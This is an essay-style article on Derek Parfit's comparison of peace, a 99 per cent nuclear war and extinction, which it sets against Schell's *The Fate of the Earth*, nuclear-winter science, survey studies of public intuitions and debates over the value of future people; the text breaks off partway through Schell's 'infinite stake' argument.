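# Derek Parfit's extinction argument and the nuclear-war ethics of the 1980s

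## Nuclear war as a threat to the human species

Derek Parfit (1942–2017) was a British moral philosopher. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the second and third outcomes is much greater than the difference between the first and second. The passage became a standard starting point for philosophical work on human extinction as distinct from the deaths of the people alive at the time. In 1982 the American journalist Jonathan Schell had published a widely read book on nuclear extinction, and in 1983 the philosopher Jeff McMahan was writing an essay on what nuclear weapons put at risk for future generations. All three wrote while scientists, governments and a large protest movement were arguing over whether a nuclear war could end the species.

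### Deterrence and the fear of war

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union built their arsenals on this principle. According to the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), each side tried to amass enough destructive power to make the other afraid to strike first. The threat works only while the other side believes it, so both governments kept their weapons ready to fire. If deterrence failed, the result would be nuclear war. By 1982 the world had about 50,000 warheads. In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) put their combined force at 1.6 million times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

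Western supporters of deterrence had to say what they would do if the choice came down to nuclear war or Soviet rule. The opposing answers were "better red than dead" and "better dead than red." The philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook debated the question in print in 1958. Russell preferred even communist domination to a war that might destroy mankind, while Hook refused to give up the threat of resistance. Both slogans concern the fate of the people making the choice, but if the war ended the species, it would also kill everyone else and prevent future generations from being born.

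Such warnings dated back to at least 1955, when Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others issued a manifesto cautioning that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race. The public mood changed around 1980. Relations between the superpowers had soured after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, NATO planned to station new American missiles in Western Europe, and very large crowds marched against them. Schell, writing as public opinion began to shift, noted that American nuclear forces had gone onto the early stages of alert three times in a couple of years, twice because of a faulty computer chip and once because of a misplaced test tape that depicted a missile attack.

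Leaders on both sides talked freely of the end of the world. Jimmy Carter spoke in his farewell address of "the survivors, if any", and a 1981 Soviet government booklet acknowledged that nuclear war might destroy all mankind. Schell complained that such statements did not distinguish between the ruin of the warring nations, the end of civilisation, the extinction of humanity and the end of all life. He wanted to know which of these outcomes the evidence supported.

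### Schell's case: ozone loss and ecological collapse

Blast, heat and local fallout might destroy every society in the Northern Hemisphere, but that alone would not show that humanity would go extinct. Schell thought the survival of the species depended on whether the earth would stay habitable. Worldwide fallout, which wipes out humanity in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, seemed a fairly modest danger. Schell relied on a 1975 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which considered a war of 10,000 megatons (one megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT). It estimated that each person in the Northern Hemisphere would receive four rems from fallout over twenty to thirty years, enough to raise the death rate from cancer by about 2 per cent.

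Damage to the ozone layer worried him far more. A nuclear fireball burns nitrogen in the air into nitrogen oxides. The heat of the explosion carries these gases into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where they destroy ozone. Since ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, more of that light reaches the ground. The 1975 estimate was that the Northern Hemisphere would lose 30 to 70 per cent of its ozone and the Southern 20 to 40 per cent, and that recovery could take thirty years.

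Schell then traced how ozone loss would harm living things. At a 70 per cent loss, sunburn would disable people after about ten minutes outdoors. Survivors who left their shelters once the fallout had faded would have to go straight back in, and with nobody able to farm they would starve. People could protect their eyes with goggles, but Frederick Urbach, a medical researcher who had irradiated mice with ultraviolet light, told Schell that losses much above 50 per cent would scar the cornea and eventually blind mammals, birds and insects. Blind insects would pollinate badly, and ultraviolet light would also harm plants directly by slowing photosynthesis and scalding or killing crops such as peas and tomatoes. In the oceans, the organisms at the bottom of the food chain were the most vulnerable. One single-celled alga escapes strong sunlight by diving, and experiments suggested that with 16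 per cent less ozone the light would kill it on the way down.

The links in this chain vary greatly in strength. The chemistry was respectable, but the ozone estimates spanned wide ranges, and the collapse of whole ecosystems was inferred from a few experiments. Schell acknowledged this. He concluded that a full-scale war "could lead to the extinction of mankind", and said that calling extinction either certain or impossible would misrepresent the evidence. The adversaries might hold back some weapons, the ozone loss might be moderate, or the ecosphere might prove resilient. No experiment could settle the question, because there is only one earth. Schell then made this uncertainty a premise of his moral argument, in which even a small risk of extinction is intolerable.

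Brian Martin, a mathematician at the Australian National University and an active member of the peace movement, thought the case was much weaker than Schell had made it look. He gave his reasons in *The fate of extinction arguments* (Martin, 1983), which he offered to three magazines, none of which printed it. His best point was that only explosions above about one megaton lift much nitrogen oxide into the stratosphere. Both superpowers had been replacing their largest warheads with greater numbers of smaller ones, so the 1975 figures described an arsenal that was being phased out. He added that sunlight at the equator already passes through about half as much ozone as at middle latitudes, and nobody had found more blindness there, in people or in animals.

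Martin calculated that killing most of humanity by blast, heat and local fallout would take 10,000 megatons on the United States, as much again on Europe, as much again on China, and so on. Schell had imagined 10,000 megatons falling on the United States alone, but the entire Soviet arsenal came to perhaps 7,500, and Martin doubted that even half of it could reach its targets. His own worst case was 500 million direct deaths, and conceivably several hundred million more if farming or the economy broke down. About 4 billion people would survive, most of them uninjured.

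Martin did allow for unexpected effects. In 1982 the atmospheric scientists Paul Crutzen and John Birks had pointed out that smoke from fires in a nuclear war could cut sunlight by a factor of 2 to 150 for several months. Martin took this to mean a lost harvest and famine in some regions. By the end of that year, others had concluded that the smoke could have much worse effects.

### Nuclear winter

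Nuclear winter is the severe cooling that researchers expect when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight after a nuclear war. Turco, Toon and three colleagues (1983), including the astronomer Carl Sagan, introduced the idea in *Nuclear winter*, a *Science* paper that used models from the study of volcanic eruptions. Sagan (1983) explained the steps leading to this cooling for policymakers in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*.

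Warheads that burst low over cities start enormous fires, which send up black, oily smoke. Where the fires merge into firestorms, the rising air can carry soot as high as the stratosphere. Explosions at ground level add fine dust. The soot absorbs sunlight, which warms the upper air and leaves the ground below dark and cold. Within one to two weeks the cloud encircles the earth. The heating also changes atmospheric circulation and pushes fine particles across the equator, so the Southern Hemisphere darkens and cools too, but less severely.

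For a war of several thousand megatons, the group calculated that average light could fall to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. A year earlier, Schell had expected a cooling of a couple of degrees Fahrenheit. At a few per cent of normal light, many plants can barely make as much food as they use. In the worst case the group modelled, a 10,000-megaton war, light across the Northern Hemisphere fell to 0.1 per cent of normal, too little for photosynthesis. Sagan reported that a drop of 12 to 15 °C alone would wipe out wheat and corn production in the United States. The marine food chain would probably collapse from the bottom up. Then, as the soot fell out of the atmosphere, the extra ultraviolet light Schell had described would also reach the surface.

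Exploding 100 megatons on city centres might be enough to keep land temperatures below freezing for months, though it would take only 1,000 fairly small warheads and less than 1 per cent of the explosive power in the world's nuclear stockpile. This undercut Martin's arithmetic, because he had assumed that weapons kill only the people they reach.

It was uncertain whether a nuclear war would kill everyone. Forty biologists met in April 1983 to consider the climate results, and Paul Ehrlich and colleagues published the findings as *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* (1983). They thought the human population might conceivably fall to prehistoric levels or below, and that extinction "cannot be excluded". Their wording is as cautious as Schell's, for a similar reason. The biologists could imagine a Northern Hemisphere with no survivors, but extinction would require everyone in the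 Southern Hemisphere to die too, and the forecast there was for less cold and darkness. Sagan named Argentina, Australia and South Africa as places where farming might at first continue. The climate model was also crude, since it tracked particles vertically but not horizontally. Sagan said a fuller treatment might reduce a predicted 40 °C drop to 30 °C.

The best-known critic was Edward Teller, a nuclear physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, recounts that Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer" and denied that anyone could know how much the climate would cool, though he did not deny that it might. Sagan had opened his article with a 1947 line of Teller's saying that an atomic war might one day endanger the survival of man. Larger studies later in the decade moderated the most extreme temperature estimates but upheld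 the general finding of a planetary catastrophe.

Another kind of sceptic accepted nuclear winter but denied that it would cause extinction. *Out on a Nuclear Limb* (1987), a review of philosophers' writings on nuclear war in the Canadian journal *Dialogue*, argued that if the hypothesis was right a large war would cause two billion deaths, "but this is still not omnicide", the killing of everyone. The world then had about five billion people, so on this estimate about three billion would have survived. American megatonnage had also fallen by 75 per cent since about 1960, because accurate small warheads destroy targets better than heavy ones. The estimate of two billion deaths may be too low even if the hypothesis was right, since the biologists had counted perhaps two billion people killed or injured directly, before the effects of cold and hunger. Even so, the reviewer was right that billions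 of deaths and the end of the species are separate claims, and that the evidence for the first was much better.

### The science in 2025 and 2026

Arsenals have shrunk since then. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of about 9,600 deployable warheads in June 2025. The National Academies reviewed the field for the US Congress and found that many earlier studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer matches the world's stockpiles. Their own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. They ran no models, did not consider fallout and gave no death toll for any scenario, so their report does not establish whether anyone would survive. They found that uncertainty builds up at every step from explosion to famine, and that it is especially large over how modern cities burn,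 how much soot the fires give off, and how people would respond.

Researchers broadly agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet sharply, but they disagree about whether a nuclear war would put that much there. According to Ross, scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe effects, while those at the laboratories that design American weapons mostly do not. Ross suspects the laboratories' motives, which is fair, but that doesn't settle how high the smoke would rise.

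*Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), from Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament, describes some scenarios for a large nuclear war in which cooling exceeds that of the last ice age at its coldest. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the notice for a Stanford lecture by Brian Toon, who co-wrote the 1983 nuclear winter paper, gives hundreds of millions of possible deaths from explosions and perhaps ten times as many from environmental change and social breakdown, a total "approaching the population of the planet". It also warns that deaths from environmental change are hard to predict.

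Newer models have revived the concern about ozone loss. In these models, soot heats the stratosphere and speeds up the destruction of ozone, so the effect does not depend on giant warheads, as Martin thought it did. Xu and colleagues cite simulations of a war between the United States and Russia in which the global loss peaks at about 75 per cent. But the soot also shades the ground for the first few years, and they calculate that skin cancer deaths would fall after such a war. Skin cancer would be a minor cause of death anyway. They say researchers have not yet quantified the harm to wild plants, animals and crops, on which Schell's whole argument rested.

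A fuller assessment is due in 2027. The United Nations has appointed 21 experts to examine effects ranging from climate to public health, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, in the first UN study of its kind since 1988. Tomonaga, one of those involved, hopes to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to Jiji Press's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*. The work published so far does not show that, but it suggests that a famine killing billions is a serious possibility. Extinction remains neither demonstrated nor excluded, roughly as Schell concluded, though smaller arsenals make it somewhat less likely.

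### Possible people and two views of value

No one could use a climate model to work out how much worse a nuclear war would be if the last survivors died too. Much of that question concerns possible people, who will exist only if others make certain choices or avoid certain disasters. For example, if a couple could have a daughter who would enjoy her life but decide to have no children, the daughter is a possible person who never becomes an actual one. Her case raises the question of whether the outcome is worse because she never exists.

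On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. If the couple are content, their childlessness is not worse at all, because the daughter they might have had never exists to miss anything. Someone who believes in impersonal value thinks that an outcome can be good or bad without being better or worse for anyone. They can say that the world with the daughter would have been better because it would have contained one more good life. The same reasoning applies to every generation that extinction in a nuclear war would prevent, so the two views imply very different judgments of how bad extinction would be.

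## Parfit's comparison of three outcomes

Much of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) argues that ethics should become more impersonal, and the comparison comes on the last two pages of its main text. He first claims that if we destroyed mankind, "as we now could", the outcome would be much worse than most people think. He then sets out three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone.

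Parfit considers peace the best of the three outcomes and extinction the worst. He asks which is wider, the gap between peace and a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, or the gap between that war and extinction. He believes most people would choose the first, which accounts for nearly all the deaths, but he thinks the second is "very much greater".

Parfit supports this by noting that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history were a single day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second (about 0.4 seconds for 5,000 years out of a billion). Killing the last 1 per cent may therefore prevent almost all of civilised history. Parfit writes "may" because he is describing a possible future rather than predicting it.

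### Lost happiness and lost achievements

Parfit names two groups who would accept his ranking for different reasons. One group, classical utilitarians, judges outcomes by total happiness minus total suffering. For them, extinction would be bad because it would prevent an enormous amount of possible happiness. Parfit credits the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick with the claim that destroying mankind would be by far the greatest of all conceivable crimes, but gives no reference.

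In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick used celibacy to examine whether a person may rightly do something that would be disastrous if everybody did it. He wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view, yet one person may stay celibate because there is no danger of everyone following suit. If anything, the example helps Parfit, since it shows that Sidgwick thought the loss of future people terrible enough even when nobody is killed.

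Sidgwick gave the reasoning behind his remark in an earlier chapter. He argued that when people live cannot affect the value of their happiness, so a utilitarian should care about posterity as much as about contemporaries, except that the effects on posterity are less certain. Where we can influence how many people will live, he thought we should aim for the largest product of their number and their average happiness. The number of people who live could be vast over a billion years.

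Parfit's other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness. They care about "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and moral progress towards a wholly just world-wide community. Extinction would end all three and prevent their highest achievements, which would have come in future centuries. Parfit takes the phrase from Sidgwick, who did not share the group's view and thought beauty and knowledge worth seeking only so far as they promote happiness or the excellence of human life.

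Parfit's chief example of unfinished work is his own subject, ethics. He says that before recent times very few atheists had made ethics their life's work, and he lists Hume, Sidgwick, a few ancient Greeks and Romans, and perhaps Buddha and Confucius. Most atheist philosophers after Sidgwick wrote only about the meaning of moral language and whether morality is objective. Few people studied non-religious ethics systematically until about 1960, so Parfit calls it the youngest and least advanced of the sciences, and the one where progress could be greatest. He also says that belief in God had prevented the free development of moral reasoning. Many religious philosophers would dispute that, but his argument depends only on the weaker claim that much of ethics remains to be worked out.

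Parfit does not say which of the two grounds is his own. Earlier in the book, he objects that classical utilitarianism implies the Repugnant Conclusion, his name for the claim that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. He looks for a theory that avoids this and several other problems, but admits that he has not found one. So he relies on the agreement between two very different groups. But these groups could disagree if the survivors' descendants lived contentedly as farmers for a million years and never recovered science. A utilitarian could still count an immense sum of happiness, while someone who cares about ideal goods would think most of what mattered had been lost.

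### No conclusion about nuclear policy

Parfit ranks the three outcomes but does not say whether governments should disarm, keep their weapons or prefer Soviet rule to war. To get from his ranking to a policy, one would have to estimate how each policy changes the chance of each outcome, which he does not do.

His nearest remarks are elsewhere in the book. In an appendix on threats, Parfit says it would be morally better merely to appear to be someone who carries out threats than to be one, which amounts to a preference for bluffing. He says this is clearest in the case of nuclear deterrence. Shortly before the three outcomes, he also discusses nuclear energy and the non-identity problem, in which a choice that changes who is born cannot be worse for those who owe their existence to it. A risky energy policy might therefore cause a catastrophe centuries later without being worse for its victims,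 who would never have existed under a safer policy. Parfit thought officials would make better decisions if they didn't know this.

### A worked example

The following illustration is not Parfit's. Take a world of 5 billion people. Going from peace to the 99 per cent war kills 4.95 billion of them. Going from there to extinction kills the remaining 50 million. Suppose that the survivors, if spared, would recover to a steady 1 billion people who live 100 years each, which means 10 million births a year. Count each birth that extinction prevents as a loss equal to one death. The loss from killing the survivors then catches up with the loss from the 99 per cent war after

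(4.95 billion − 50 million) ÷ 10 million a year = 490 years.

This assumes an immediate recovery. A slow recovery would push the date back, but a billion years leaves ample time. At 10 million births a year, the total number of births over that period would be about two million times the number of deaths in the 99 per cent war.

But the calculation counts only deaths as the loss from the 99 per cent war, which could also prevent births. If peace would have kept the population at 5 billion, with the same long lives, 50 million people would have been born each year. If the recovered world stays at 1 billion, 40 million fewer are born each year. Killing the survivors would prevent only another 10 million births a year, so the second loss would always be smaller than the first. Parfit's ranking holds on the utilitarian ground only if the survivors' descendants come reasonably close to the future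 that peace would have brought.

Let V be the value of the future after peace, and suppose the future after the 99 per cent war is worth a fraction f of V. Over a very long future, the deaths in the war itself hardly affect the total. The 99 per cent war reduces the value of the future by (1 − f)V, and killing the survivors removes the remaining fV. The second loss is greater than the first only if f is more than a half, and "very much greater" only if f is close to 1.

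Uncertain recovery works in the same way. If the survivors would probably have died out anyway, the 99 per cent war has already destroyed most of the expected future, and killing them adds little. Cutting the expected births to 1 million a year to reflect a 10 per cent chance of recovery, which moves the 490 years to 4,900, leaves out this loss from the war itself. Suppose that peace would have secured the future, that any recovery would be complete, and that without recovery the survivors would soon die out. A 10 per cent chance of recovery then makes the 99 per cent war about nine times as great a loss as the killing of the survivors, and a 90 per cent chance reverses the ratio. Peace does not guarantee a long future, though. If it gave humanity only an 80 per cent chance of one, the survivors would need better than a 40 per cent chance for Parfit's ranking to hold. Parfit could reply that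 a war whose survivors soon die out is really a case of extinction. That would preserve his ranking, but nobody could tell on the day the war ended which kind of war it had been.

The crossing point comes later if unborn lives count for less. In the simple case, where recovery is certain and the 99 per cent war prevents no births, it is 4,900 years if a prevented birth matters a tenth as much as a death, and 490,000 years if it matters a thousandth as much. Over a billion years, the weight would have to fall below about one two-millionth before the ranking changed.

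A yearly discount damages Parfit's argument far more. If births count for 1 per cent less with each year that passes, all future births together are worth only about 1 billion present lives, too few to make up the difference of 4.9 billion. They also fall short at any rate above roughly 0.2 per cent a year. Sidgwick's principle forbids discounting happiness merely because it comes later, but he did allow for doubt about whether later people will exist. A constant yearly risk of extinction from other causes has the same mathematical effect as a discount. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, humanity would last about a century on average. Parfit's argument therefore requires both a habitable planet and people who survive on it for a long time.

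If unborn lives don't count, the outcomes differ only in how many people die, and a war that kills 99 per cent of people is 99 times as great a loss as the killing of the remaining 1 per cent. Those who hold that nobody is harmed by not being born will accept this conclusion, however long humanity might otherwise have survived.

### Could the survivors rebuild?

Parfit offers no argument that 1 per cent of humanity could recover. Surviving looks easier than recovering. As *Extinction of the human species* points out, to cause extinction a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people inhabit, and leave the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. The survivors would still number fifty million, but they would face the same cold and hunger that had killed everyone else, and the biologists who studied nuclear winter in 1983 did not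 rule out extinction.

Few people have studied what would happen next. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, an interview from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says Rodriguez may have spent more time on the question than anyone else, and cites Parfit's comparison as a reason it matters. She describes her work on whether collapse would lead to extinction as a first step. In a companion piece on recovery, she considers how humanity might stagnate for millennia. Her example is global warming so severe that farming would be much harder than it was for the earliest farmers, and temperatures would not return to current levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

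Haydn Belfield, who has written a book chapter on collapse and recovery, is more confident. He judged both extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery to be unlikely, in a comment on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a Happier World video based on a chapter by the philosopher William MacAskill. *Population After a Catastrophe* is more pessimistic, arguing that a catastrophe would make a future of expansion into space significantly less likely and that a society that did recover would probably have values very different from ours. Populations do not grow automatically when there is room for them, so the rapid growth of the last few centuries may be a poor guide to what survivors would do.

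No one has observed a collapse on this scale, so all of this is informed guesswork. It suggests that survival is more likely than not, and perhaps recovery too. That may be enough to support Parfit's ranking, but not his claim that the difference is "very much greater", which requires near-confidence that the survivors would regain most of what the war had destroyed.

### Would the future be good?

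The utilitarian argument also depends on future lives containing more happiness than suffering. Sidgwick acknowledged that he was assuming this and that "thoughtful persons" had denied it. His evidence was that the great majority of people act as if death were one of the worst evils, for themselves and for those they love. This is weak evidence, because people may dread death even when their lives contain more pain than pleasure, and the behaviour of Victorians is little guide to life a million years later. If the average life turned out slightly bad, each further generation would lower the total, and the utilitarian argument would count in favour of extinction.

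Sidgwick thought it arbitrary to leave any sentient being's pleasure out of the total, and his remark about the greatest crime assumes that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. A utilitarian who believed that the suffering people cause animals outweighs human happiness would have to subtract that suffering from the total.

The argument from ideal goods depends less on future people being happy, because great science and art can come out of miserable centuries. But moral progress can stall or go backwards. Parfit first says that the highest achievements "would" come in future centuries, and then, more cautiously, that there "could" be higher ones. He concludes only that high hopes are not irrational.

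### What most people think

Parfit gave no evidence for his claim about what most people believe. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested it in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced "a nuclear war" with "a catastrophe", and replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because peace has pleasant associations. They also lowered 99 per cent to 80 per cent to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or between 80 and 100 per cent dying.

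In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions. The first was the plain question. The second replaced humanity with zebras, as the researchers expected people to dwell less on the victims. In the third, the sterilisation version, the catastrophe killed nobody but left 80 or 100 per cent of people unable to have children. The fourth added a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless it went extinct. In the last, participants read that humanity would reach a very long future, better than today in every way, with no war, crime or sadness, even after losing 80 per cent of its people. The team repeated all five versions with 855 Americans, and the first and last with 196 Oxford students. The table gives the percentage of those asked who agreed with Parfit that the step to extinction was the greater one.

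| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23.5 | 18.8 | 36.9 |
| Zebras | 44.3 | 34.6 | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 46.6 | 28.8 | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50.3 | 39.5 | not asked |
| Long and very good future | 76.7 | 66.9 | 76.8 |

Parfit was right about most people, and the change from 99 to 80 per cent makes the result more convincing. In his version, the war kills 99 times as many people as the final step to extinction does. In the experiment, the ratio is four to one, and recovery is easier to imagine. Both changes should have pushed people towards his own answer, yet fewer than a quarter of the British participants gave it. The percentages exclude everyone who ranked the outcomes differently, including about a third of the students who got the plain question.

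Sterilisation comes closest to Sidgwick's example, since only future people are lost. But most participants in both countries thought the step from sterilising nobody to sterilising 80 per cent was greater than the step from 80 per cent to everyone. Among the Americans, the difference between these answers and those to the plain question was too small to rule out chance. Perhaps participants were thinking of the people who wanted children and could no longer have them, most of whom would already be affected at 80 per cent.

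Schubert and colleagues concluded that people concentrate on immediate suffering and neglect the long term. The last row of the table partly supports this. When respondents are told that recovery and a wonderful future are certain, most agree with Parfit. But that future is far better than any he promised, and that version's description of extinction also mentions the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture, which the plain question does not.

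The team also surveyed 71 people, recruited partly through an effective altruism newsletter, who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those who ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 of 28 gave Parfit's answer to the plain question, and 35 of 37 did so when told of the very good future. Many of them had probably met his argument before, so their answers are weak evidence of what an ordinary person would conclude after thinking it over.

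No other research team seems to have repeated the three-outcome experiment. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China a simpler question, whether extinction within the next hundred years would be good or bad. In each of three samples, between 66 and 70 per cent said it would be bad and fewer than 10 per cent said it would be good. Americans ranked preventing it sixth out of eight social priorities, below law and order but above transport. The loss of all human progress was among the reasons they found strongest, and it is close to Parfit's argument from ideal goods.

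Some people may also value the continuation of humanity for its own sake. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a study that Coleman, Caviola and colleagues presented as a conference poster, participants preferred a humanity that lasts longer with fewer people alive at a time, such as 1 million people for 300,000 years. Valuing total happiness or great achievements does not fully explain that preference.

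## Schell and Sagan on the loss of future generations

Two years before Parfit published his comparison, Schell distinguished the extinction of the human species from the deaths of its members. In "The Second Death", the middle chapter of *The Fate of the Earth*, he imagined two catastrophes. In the first, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive on a still habitable earth, and their descendants may one day restore the population to its former size. In the second, a substance gets into the environment and sterilises everyone but does no other harm, so humanity gradually dies out without anyone dying early.

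In the war, billions die but humanity survives, whereas the sterilisation causes extinction without a single premature death. Schell feared that readers overwhelmed by the deaths would overlook the further loss, the death of mankind. He called this the second death and described it as "in a sense even huger" than the untimely death of everyone alive.

The two cases show that the losses are distinct, but they don't show which is greater, and Schell doesn't argue that point when he introduces them. The sterilisation case also isolates the loss of future generations less cleanly than it seems to. When Schell returns to it fifty pages later, he imagines the last generation finding marriage, politics, art and learning futile, and wonders whether they would want to go on living. Someone who cares only about harm to actual people could therefore call the sterilisation terrible without giving the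 unborn any weight. A cleaner test would suppose that the last generation didn't mind being the last.

### The common world

Schell took his account of what extinction destroys from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she distinguished a person's private feelings, thoughts and sensations, which end at death, from a "common world" of institutions, cities, art and science. People enter the common world at birth, leave it at death, and share it with those who lived before them and those who will live after. It lasts because its contents appear in public, where later generations can find them.

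In Schell's version, each death ends one private realm while the common world carries on. Extinction ends the common world, because nobody new arrives to inherit it. Schell also draws on Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. Burke accused the French revolutionaries of squandering in a few years what centuries had built up. France still had heirs after the revolution, but a nuclear war could destroy both the inheritance and everyone who might have received it.

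This is close to Parfit's argument from ideal goods, though Parfit emphasizes achievements still to come. The common world includes what the dead have made, and it matters to people now because much of what they do assumes that others will follow. But Schell refused to rank achievements above people. He wrote that books, buildings and governments exist for the sake of life, and that it would be wrong to want future generations merely as an audience for our art or as workers to finish our projects. By that reasoning, it would also be wrong to want humanity to survive only so that science could reach its peak.

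Schell found it surprising that Arendt had "never addressed the issue of nuclear arms", but she had written about them in *Europe and the Atom Bomb* (Arendt, 1954), published in *Commonweal*. She also discussed nuclear tests and "the threat of total annihilation" in *Partisan Review* (Arendt, 1962). Schell himself quotes her comparing a victory for the concentration camps with the use of the hydrogen bomb. In his later essay on her, *In Search of a Miracle* (2010), he said only that she gave the weapons "no sustained attention".

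The later essay also explains why Schell found Arendt so useful. Arendt ranked genocide first among the crimes of the twentieth century because it destroys a people's culture and its power to renew itself, as well as the individuals it kills. A nuclear holocaust could do this to every people at once. For this idea, van Munster and Sylvest (2021), in *Nuclear weapons, extinction, and the Anthropocene*, credit Schell with an early account of extinction as different in kind from mass death. The comparison makes it plausible that killing can destroy more than the lives it ends. But after a genocide, outsiders can mourn, remember and punish, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so.

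### Can anyone measure the loss?

Schell also thought the loss was beyond measurement because no one would be left to judge how bad it had been. People judge tools by their usefulness, politics by its justice, art by its beauty and conduct by its goodness. When these values conflict, they appeal to the common good. He argued that all of these standards presuppose human beings, since nothing is useful without someone to use it and there can be no justice without a society. Mankind is therefore the source of worth and does not itself have a measurable amount of it. Imagining a god or an alien looking at the ruins does not help, because that assumes an observer who survives the extinction.

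This argument rests on a confusion between the people who apply a standard and the things they apply it to. Only living people can judge, but they can judge a future without people in it. Anyone who makes a will makes a similar judgment about the world after their own death. Someone who thinks happiness is good can say today that a universe without any would be worse. Schell himself compares the two losses when he calls one "even huger" than the other.

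### Who suffers extinction?

Schell noticed that the larger the nuclear attack he imagined, the less there was to say about it. An attack of tens or hundreds of megatons leaves many kinds of suffering to describe. At thousands of megatons, fewer people survive to suffer, and extinction leaves no one. The dead will not grieve, and people who are never born cannot regret missing their lives. We can sympathise with descendants who run short of oil or food, but after extinction there would be no descendants to sympathise with.

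Schell argued that the living suffer from extinction beforehand, because the prospect of it darkens their lives. He thought doubt about the future unsettles couples who marry and have children, politicians who promise a better world for our grandchildren, and artists who work for posterity. He conceded that no one can prove the danger changes how people live, and his evidence is thin. He linked the danger to pornography, short-lived attachments and the art performances then called "happenings", all of which could easily have other causes.

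Even if Schell was right about all of that, the second death would not be worse than billions of ordinary ones. Anxiety and broken attachments are bad, but nowhere near as bad as everyone dying early. If the harm lay entirely in anticipation, a war that surprised a carefree world would involve no second loss, and the best remedy would be to keep people ignorant. He believed the opposite, and considered public indifference to the danger a kind of sickness.

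Schell returned to this difficulty near the end of the chapter. He granted that extinction is no loss, since "there cannot be loss when there is no ...". But he argued that if future people are born, they can be glad of it, even though they would never have missed it. The living should therefore want them to be born "for their own sakes". On this account, the damage to life in the present is only a side effect of failing to value future people.

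That is a coherent reason for wanting descendants, but it doesn't support what Schell said about sterilisation. If a loss requires a loser, nothing is lost when future generations never exist. To call their absence a huge loss, Schell has to give up that principle and accept impersonal value. The common world doesn't justify the claim either, because it explains why the living need successors, whereas Schell had insisted on wanting them for their own sakes.

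Schell did not assume that future generations would be happy. He wrote that saving them will bring them every kind of suffering, and he compared the right attitude towards them to the love of parents who want their child to exist whatever the child is like. His argument does not depend on happiness outweighing suffering in the long run, as a classical utilitarian's does. But unconditional love seems the wrong guide for a couple who know that any child of theirs would live in constant agony.

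### Staking mankind for freedom

Some people thought freedom might be worth the risk. Schell's example is the German philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote in *The Future of Mankind* (1958) that all life, as well as an individual's, can be "staked and sacrificed" for a life worth living. Jaspers was extending an idea that goes back to Socrates, who refused to flee Athens because he put living rightly above staying alive.

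Schell replied that an individual can die for others, as Socrates died in the service of a city that outlived him, but mankind has no others to die for. He compared sacrificing the species for liberty to burning down a house in order to redecorate the living room. He also argued that what Jaspers called sacrifice was really aggression, because one or two countries were claiming a right to endanger all the rest, and nobody was proposing that the whole world choose to die. Even a unanimous vote of the living would not make that choice right, in his view, because nobody had consulted the unborn.

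The point about aggression is the strongest because, unlike the house analogy, it applies to people who only run the risk as well as to those who intend the sacrifice. Jaspers wrote "staked" as well as "sacrificed", and someone who takes a small chance of extinction to resist tyranny hopes that people will survive to enjoy their freedom. Homeowners also accept some risk to the house when they light fires and cook dinner.

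Schell was equally worried that, if survival justified any means, governments could excuse every crime short of extinction. He saw early signs of this in the détente of the 1970s, when the superpowers tried to improve relations. The Soviet authorities called their critics "wreckers of détente", and Richard Nixon asked Americans to accept violations of the Constitution as a small sacrifice for peace. Schell considered repression a much smaller danger than extinction, because any regime can eventually fall. But he did not think the duty to save the species justified committing crimes.

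### An infinite stake

At the end of his opening chapter, Schell argued against taking even a small risk of extinction. The risk may be only a fraction, he wrote, but the stake is infinite, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concluded that the possibility of extinction is morally the same as its certainty, so everyone should treat nuclear weapons as if their use would definitely end the species.

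The usual way to compare risks is to multiply the size of each loss by its probability, which gives the expected loss. If extinction is infinitely bad, this produces

1% × ∞ = ∞ and 20% × ∞ = ∞.

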